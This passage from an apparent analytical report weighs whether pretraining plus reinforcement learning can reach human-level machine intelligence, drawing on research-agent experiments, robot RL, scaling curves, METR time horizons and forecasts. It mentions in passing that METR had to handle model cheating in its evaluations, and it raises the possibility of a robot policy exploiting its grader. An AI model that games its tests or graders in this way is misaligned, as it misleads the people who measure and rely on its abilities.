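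The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents began well, with hypotheses similar to the authors' own early ideas, but gave up on these too quickly. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, based largely on small or artificial tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One reviewer called that conclusion a "huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

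The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, but it usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts firmly rejected. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight.

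Kirgis and colleagues suggest that there may be a gap between AI's ability to judge research and its ability to produce it. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could make quick progress by using their verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. The experiment can't establish that they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

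To check whether the agent software was to blame, the researchers gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. It used a better dataset but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The original authors also worked on their papers for months. Stronger models have come out since, so the results describe agents in mid-2026 and do not set a limit on later ones.

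### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

If RL on mathematics and programming also made models better at management and research, developers would not need good graders for those fields. This is plausible to some extent, because planning, checking one's work and abandoning a bad approach are useful almost everywhere. Abram expects some carry-over, and notes that asking models to reason step by step helped with many kinds of task even before developers trained them to do it. Tsvi replies that people who extrapolate from success on familiar tasks to success on truly novel ones have not justified doing so.

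Abram partly agrees. In his experience, a language model could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as an interactive textbook would, but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in a new way. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 make this example seem outdated. But they are weak evidence about work that no program can check, because mathematics is the field where models can most easily practice with a program checking their answers.

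DeepSeek-R1-Zero was excellent at competition mathematics but poor at following instructions, which suggests that there are limits to how far skill learned from checkable problems carries over to other tasks. The natural-language proofs that won gold medals at the 2025 olympiad are more encouraging, because a program that compares final answers with a key can't mark a proof. But we don't know what the companies that produced them used to grade proofs during training.

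Outside mathematics, Kirgis and colleagues found in 2026 that AI agents were good at the part of research where an experiment either runs or crashes, but poor at the part that depends on judgement. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app. These results fit the view that RL helps mainly on tasks fairly close to those where developers can apply it. The contrast could also have other causes. For example, published papers seldom record dead ends, so models are trained on few examples of researchers deciding to start again. A cleaner test would train copies of one base model with and without RL on checkable tasks, then have experts judge their work on open-ended tasks without knowing which copy produced it.

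### Robots that improve on what they copied

HLMI in the 2021 sense doesn't include physical work, but robots are a good test of whether the combination needs exact rules. Every attempt takes real time, cloth and liquids are hard to simulate, and it is hard to write a program that checks whether a shirt is folded properly.

Developers usually start with imitation. People operate a robot by remote control, and a vision-language-action model learns to turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements the operators made. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence then added RL. The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the software uses these predictions to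 mark each recorded action as good or bad. The main model trains on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the software always sets that input to "good", so the model can learn from failures without repeating them.

After this practice, the robot made more than twice as many espressos per hour as before, with a similar gain in folding varied laundry. Failures on those tasks fell by about half. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which the earlier model often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations or corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

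Researchers have since reported large gains from much less practice. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) freezes the large model and trains a small network to adjust its movements, with a penalty for changing them too much. This made the robot up to three times as fast at the hardest part of a task. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) updates the large model as well, and needed an average of 19 minutes of robot data per task. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) takes its feedback from a learned world model, a network that predicts how the scene will look.

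| Work | Task | Source of the reward | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Inserting a screw | A person | 20% | 65% |
| Dong and colleagues | Average of eight tasks | Hand-written programs | 68% | 100% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | Average of four tasks | A learned world model | 43.4% | 75.1% |

The tasks differ, so these figures do not show which method is best. The 100% success rate comes from 30 trials of each task, and a robot that failed one time in ten would have about a 4% chance of passing 30 trials in a row.

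Dong and colleagues also tested an RL method that doesn't use the pretrained model. On four of the tasks it averaged 5.5 successes out of 30, compared with 18.8 for imitation alone and 30 for the combination. With extra practice on two of them, it reached 27 for picking up a cube and 13 for a pool shot. This supports the weak form of the necessity claim, at least for this amount of practice and a wide range of starting positions. More imitation was not enough either. In a descendant of DAgger, a person takes over whenever the robot goes wrong, and the robot copies the corrections. This raised the average over all eight tasks only from 20.5 to 22.1, and it made the robot worse at the pool shot.

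The rewards in these experiments did not have to be exact. Dong and colleagues' programs were right more than 95% of the time, and one of them judged a scooping task by counting candy-coloured pixels. The learned world model also succeeded, and trials on real robots confirmed that the policy had improved and had not merely learned to exploit its grader. But a robot's result is visible within minutes, and almost anyone can tell whether a plug is in its socket. Amin and colleagues still relied on people to label attempts and reset the scene. The results of management decisions take much longer to appear, and experts may disagree about them even then.

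### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, whereas a new employee who gets a client's name wrong will usually get it right the next day. This is why Jerry Tworek thinks continual learning is a missing piece. Tsvi adds that current models need far more examples than people do, and that children mostly form concepts such as "chair" on their own and learn the word later. This objection matters for HLMI because many jobs depend on knowledge that exists only inside one organisation.

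One reply is that a model doesn't need to change if it can reread everything that has happened. Suppose an employee reads and hears 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens. A model that could take in a million tokens at once would have room for about 37 working days. After that, software would have to condense the record. Within six days, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lost track of rules they had acknowledged about the length of the paper and the time to spend exploring, as the software shortened their history.

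An agent can also keep written notes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, wrote down what they had learned from a complex board game but had not improved after 30 attempts. However, GPT-6 Astra improved on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, which suggests that some failures of memory come from the software around the model. Even good notes help only with knowledge that someone can put into words, which may not include a negotiator's sense of when to stop pushing.

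The remaining reply is to keep training the model as it works. Robots already do something like this, and 19 minutes of practice is quick by human standards. But the result is a specialist in one task. Amin and colleagues also restarted each round of training from the original pretrained model, which helped keep the policy from drifting. An office assistant would have to learn one firm's habits from a few corrections, without a clear success signal and without getting worse at everything else.

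Abram doubts that models fundamentally need so many examples. Larger models generally learn more from the same amount of data, and researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have trained models to about the level of GPT-2 on roughly as much language as a person encounters. That is good evidence that pretraining could use less text, but GPT-2 was a weak model, and learning a language efficiently is different from remembering a correction.

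Developers could also get around the problem by collecting records from thousands of workplaces and training the next version of the model on them. No single copy would then have to learn quickly. This could work well for skills that many employers need, such as handling a complaint or planning a building project. It would do little to help the model keep up with recent changes at a particular firm, such as its most important client changing its mind that morning.

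## What does the hypothesis imply for when HLMI arrives?

In early 2025, most of the AI researchers who answered a large survey thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Most of those who answered its questions on reasoning also thought that a machine would need a large share of symbolic techniques to reason as well as people do. If they are right, forecasts that extend present trends probably give dates that are too early.

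### What researchers expect

The survey is part of a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025), one of the field's main scientific societies. It had 475 respondents, and slightly more than 55% of them, or about 260, chose to answer the questions on reasoning. One question asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less.

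It is hard to know what these percentages measure. For AlphaProof, a respondent could count the share of computing power that goes to Lean, the share of the code, or the share of proof steps that Lean has to accept, which is 100%. Nobody answered between 25% and 50%, so respondents probably chose from a few fixed options. About 37% of respondents answered at least 50% but below 75%, and some may have picked this middle option because the question was unclear.

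The same people also seem to have used "symbolic" loosely. Only 23.7% thought reasoning had to use a formal system and a solver, and only 37.4% thought it had to guarantee correct results. Many of those who wanted at least half of the techniques to be symbolic must therefore have meant something weaker than the separate logic engine that the architecture version usually calls for.

The results also depend on who answered. Two thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in academia, 53% were in North America and about a fifth were students. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their research, so people who work on logic or planning were probably overrepresented. The report appeared in March 2025, a few months before two language models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad without a formal prover, so some respondents might answer differently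 now.

In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The headline mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches to AI, and people could read it in different ways. Someone who took it to mean larger pretraining runs could agree with the 76% and still expect pretraining followed by RL to reach HLMI, while someone who agreed and counted RL as a current approach was denying that the two ingredients are sufficient. On either reading, the answers are not evidence about whether the two ingredients are necessary. In the much smaller Cybernews poll of October 2026, 45.6% thought that current methods were or might be sufficient, but the questions and respondents were different, so we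 can't tell how far opinion has moved.

Müller and Bostrom had asked about methods more directly in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people to choose from a list of research approaches the ones that might contribute most to HLMI, and 170 replied. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives these results, among others.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
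| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

Respondents could choose any number of approaches and chose between four and five on average, so most of them expected some kind of combination. But the list did not include imitation learning, RL or search, and Müller and Bostrom call the list eclectic and say the particular options are not very significant. The answers also varied by group. Among those who had attended conferences on AGI, 46% chose whole brain emulation (running a detailed model of a brain on a computer), while none of the highly cited AI researchers did.

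With hindsight, the experts were not especially good at picking methods. Neural networks and large datasets produced today's leading systems, but more respondents chose cognitive science than chose either of them. Half of the respondents gave a year before 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI, and Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the methods people favoured and the dates they predicted. In principle the two should be related, because some methods depend on resources that grow at a steady rate and others on ideas that nobody has had yet.

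### A model with several routes

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project tried to make this connection explicit. Part of its timeline model estimates a date for each of several routes to HLMI, including simulated evolution, current deep learning with ordinary improvements, a statistical-symbolic hybrid, and brain emulation. A route succeeds once both its hardware and its software are ready, and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds. The full model then averages this result with cruder estimates, such as those based on how long other ambitious technologies took.

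The model estimates when the hardware will be ready by dividing the likely budget of an HLMI project by the price of computing power, then comparing the result with an estimate of how much computation the route needs. For deep learning, that estimate is a weighted average of several guesses, one of which starts from the amount of computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. For the hybrid, the model multiplies the deep learning figure by a factor that can be above or below 1. Suppose deep learning needs 10³⁰ operations and the factor is 0.1. The hybrid then needs 10²⁹ operations, and if the affordable amount grows tenfold a year, its hardware is ready a year sooner.

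The hybrid's software is much harder to estimate, and the project's researchers say they are unsure how to do it. They treat success as more likely if improvements in intelligence are easy to find near the human level, and as less likely the more weight someone gives to Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". The second assumption is open to Byrnes's objection that people need not build symbolic systems by hand.

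Combining the routes raises a question about probability. Suppose that by some year deep learning has a 0.4 chance of having reached HLMI, the hybrid 0.3 and brain emulation 0.1. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.62

If the routes overlap completely, so that the less likely ones succeed only in worlds where deep learning also succeeds, the total is 0.4 and the hybrid adds nothing. If the routes are independent, the hybrid adds 16 percentage points, because the total without it would be 0.46.

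The routes' chances of success are probably partly linked. All of them would benefit from cheaper chips and larger budgets, and all would suffer if human-level intelligence turned out to be harder than expected. But deep learning's failure might also help a hybrid succeed, if researchers and money moved over to it. To argue that the hybrid route brings HLMI closer, one has to show that it could succeed where deep learning would not, which is a stronger claim than that it could work.

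The project's researchers also point out two biases that pull in opposite directions. The model uses the earliest date among several routes, which tends to be too early because it often belongs to a route whose date someone has underestimated. Suppose three routes will all succeed in 2045, and each estimate has an independent, equal chance of being too early or too late. The earliest estimate will be too early seven times out of eight. Within each route, the model uses the date of the last requirement to be met, which tends to be too late. If a route has two requirements that will both be met in 2045, the later estimate will be too late three times out of four. The researchers do not know which bias is larger and correct for neither.

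Today's combination of pretraining and RL falls under the deep learning route, because the model's hybrid route includes only systems with their own symbolic methods. Evidence for the training version of the hypothesis should therefore make the deep learning route more likely, and evidence for the architecture version should make the hybrid route more likely.

### What each version implies

Under the training version, HLMI arrives once developers have enough computing power, enough tasks for models to practise on, and good enough verifiers, so its date depends on whichever comes last. If developers have the computing power by 2029 and the tasks by 2031, but can't build a trustworthy verifier for management until 2038, HLMI arrives in 2038 at the earliest. A forecaster who looked only at computing power would predict 2029, at least nine years too early.

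Computing power is the easiest of these to forecast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the growth of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending by about 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 4.5 a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years instead of three. A funding slump would therefore delay HLMI under the training version but would not stop progress.

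The limited stock of human text could also slow progress toward HLMI. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think developers may overcome this limit fairly smoothly with data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. They think it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Relying on generated data would make practice tasks and verifiers more important.

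Under the architecture version, the kind of forecast depends on whether engineers already have the symbolic component. If they do, as with a proof checker or a planner, the date still depends mainly on computing power, adjusted by the factor for hybrids. If HLMI needs an algorithm that nobody has discovered, the growth of computing power is little help in predicting when it will come.

The forum post *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* works through such a case, assuming for the sake of argument that human intelligence relies on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, perhaps one that infers programs from data. A common estimate is that a computer would need about 10¹⁵ operations per second to match a brain. Running it for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, would take 10²⁴ operations, which would have cost around $10 million in 2019. That is about 50,000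 times fewer operations than the largest training run that Villalobos and colleagues thought the stock of human text could support. On these assumptions, the hardware has been affordable for years, and only the learning algorithm is missing.

Progress could be quick once someone had the idea. Deep learning took about seven years to get from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to GPT-2, and the post guesses that a new algorithm might take three to six years to reach a similar stage, because much of the equipment and expertise already exists. It gives a more than 25% chance that industrial systems would arrive within ten years of the discovery, and a similar chance that training one would cost less than $10 million. These probabilities are modest and depend on assumptions that the post's author does not fully accept.

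The wait for the discovery itself is much harder to estimate. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project counted about six proposed routes to HLMI in the first 65 years of AI, or roughly a 9% chance of a new one each year. At that rate, there would be an even chance of finding a working route within about seven years if every new route worked, or within about 30 years if only one in four did. Nobody knows the right fraction, so the forecast should be very wide, with some chance of HLMI soon and a good chance of a long wait. AI systems might shorten the wait by helping with the search. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at deciding which ideas to keep, and a search for a new kind of learning algorithm would depend heavily on that judgement.

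If a company such as Ineffable Intelligence succeeded without human data, the stock of human text would no longer limit developers. That would bring HLMI closer only if a shortage of text had been holding them back. A learner that starts without text needs even more practice than a pretrained model, so when it reached HLMI would depend more on fast simulators and reliable verifiers.

### How much further can RL go?

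The training version's forecast depends on how much RL improves a model for each increase in computing power. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, where a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured how often the models solved 1,000 similar problems kept out of the training. Success followed an S-shaped curve,

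R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

where C is the computing power spent on RL, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the model approaches. M is the amount of computing power that produces half of the total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular changes, including reordering the problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Methods that looked better in small experiments were sometimes worse at scale. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run that used their best recipe, and closely predicted the next 50,000.

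This makes RL look more predictable, but it doesn't show where the ceiling for HLMI is. The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, and developers can change both. A larger model had a higher ceiling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL computing power. Larger pretrained models therefore make RL more productive, which is further evidence that the ingredients work better together. Anything that slows pretraining, such as a shortage of text, could also slow RL.

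Even the shape of the curve is uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at a scale most researchers can't afford. Several groups have instead fitted a straight line, in which each doubling of computing power raises performance by the same amount. Both formulas fit the existing data very well. To see why the choice matters, suppose the S-curve starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1, and the line is drawn to agree with it around the midpoint.

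| GPU-hours | Success on the S-curve | Success on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 84% |

A researcher with data from the first three rows could not choose between them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that in mathematics, predictions were highly reliable up to about twice the computing power used for the fit, but they varied more in coding and planning. A forecast of HLMI has to extrapolate much further, and to tasks that are much harder to check.

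Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), argues that the gains from RL will soon become too expensive. He bases this on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In one, the AIME score rises from about 20% to 80% as the model uses 100 times as much computing power to answer. In the other, it rises from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL training. The second slope is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times as much training. A later chart for o3, the next model, is roughly consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much training.

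Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining than the last. Other researchers estimate that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times more computing power at the time of answering. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten for the same improvement, matching the step with RL would take about a million times more RL.

Developers have so far been able to improve models through RL with little extra computing power because they began with so little RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much computing power as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If RL uses 1% as much as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total computing power for training by about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that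 point in July 2025. Ord thought that other developers were close behind, and that after one more tenfold increase, RL would no longer bring gains for little extra computing power.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is a lot to conclude from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. If OpenAI's curve became twice as steep, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. Epoch AI warns that those experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

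The reply also deals with the cost of running models that think for a long time. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. If the faster rate holds, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $500 two years later. Falling prices matter because some definitions of HLMI require machines to be cheaper than people. A model could meet the 2021 definition at enormous expense, then meet the stricter one within a few years without gaining any new ability.

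Ord makes a strong case about costs but a weaker one that they will limit progress. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a million-fold increase would take ten years. Ord calculates that it would also need five years of the world's electricity, so hardware is unlikely to provide all of it. If algorithms also keep improving, effective compute could grow a million-fold in six years at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate. This assumes that better algorithms help RL as much as they have helped other training, which nobody has shown. If they do, a slowdown in RL would delay HLMI by some years under the training version, but by much less than waiting for an unknown discovery would.

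### Have the trends changed since RL arrived?

METR's time horizons (the task lengths at which models succeed half the time) and Epoch AI's capabilities index both cover the years before and after developers began large-scale RL.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
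| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the recent pace are slower, at about four months per doubling. For example, the UK AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

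The early part of this record supports imitation more than its critics might expect. For about five years, horizons grew exponentially mainly because developers trained larger models on more text. Growth then sped up when they added large amounts of RL, as the weak form of the necessity claim predicts. But spending also rose sharply in those years, and developers improved the harnesses that let models work on long tasks. We can't observe how fast horizons would have grown with those changes but without RL.

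Two weaknesses limit what we can infer about HLMI from the horizon. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The tasks are also mostly software work whose results can be scored automatically, so the trend reflects progress in the part of the training version that already works best.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers a wider range by combining the results of many benchmarks on one scale, so that models that took different tests can be compared. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, and to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Progress averaged about 9 points a year over the first 21 months and 14 over the next 21.

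Models trained to reason by RL can't have started the acceleration if Epoch AI is right to date it to April 2024, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until that September. The date might be wrong by some months, because Epoch AI estimated it from a limited number of leading models. Other changes, such as better training data, may have started the acceleration, with RL then keeping up a pace that would otherwise have fallen. The index shows that progress got faster at about the time the recipe changed, but it can't separate the effect of RL from that of other changes.

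The index provides an early test of Ord's argument. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, the best score rose by about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the average since 2024. The end of cheap RL has not yet slowed overall progress. Either better methods have made up for it, as Epoch AI suggested they might, or developers still had a last round of cheap gains left. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he still expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", which the next year or two of results should test.

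### Why current forecasts differ so much

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts largely on METR's trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the second half of 2028. It would reach 2,000 hours in late 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, and in the spring of 2030 at the older pace of about seven months, a difference of less than three years.

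This milestone falls short of HLMI, because an AI system that completed half of all year-long software projects might still be unable to run a sales team. The project's forecasting model uses the horizon to estimate when AI could take over programming at an AI company, and then estimates how much faster research would become. The forecast treats the training version as roughly correct, at least until AI systems do most of the research. If HLMI needs an unknown algorithm, the forecast could come true only if those systems find it. The forecast also depends on research skill carrying over from tasks that a program can grade to tasks that it can't, or on developers finding good ways to grade the rest.

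The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, gets much later dates by asking people. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Combining the experts' two answers gives only about a 40% chance of that agreement by 2050.

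Part of the difference comes from the definition. The institute's AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2021 definition of HLMI is less demanding, so HLMI in that sense could arrive considerably earlier. The wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 years, but the large differences between earlier survey questions suggest it could explain some of it.

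The institute's question also leaves the method open. One expert may expect pretraining and RL to be enough by 2035, while another expects to wait decades for a missing idea, and the median combines both forecasts. The median therefore allows for the possibility that the training version is wrong, which an extrapolation of horizons largely does not. But nobody can tell from the median which assumptions produced it, or what evidence should change it. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

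That record is a good reason to move the institute's dates earlier, but it is a better guide to tasks that benchmarks can score than to the rest of HLMI. Someone who expects skills to carry over from mathematics and code to management should favor dates much closer to the AI Futures Project's. Someone who thinks each new field will need its own graders, or that a machine must first become able to keep learning on the job, has reason to stay nearer to the expert panel's dates, even if AI systems keep beating the panel's predictions about benchmarks.
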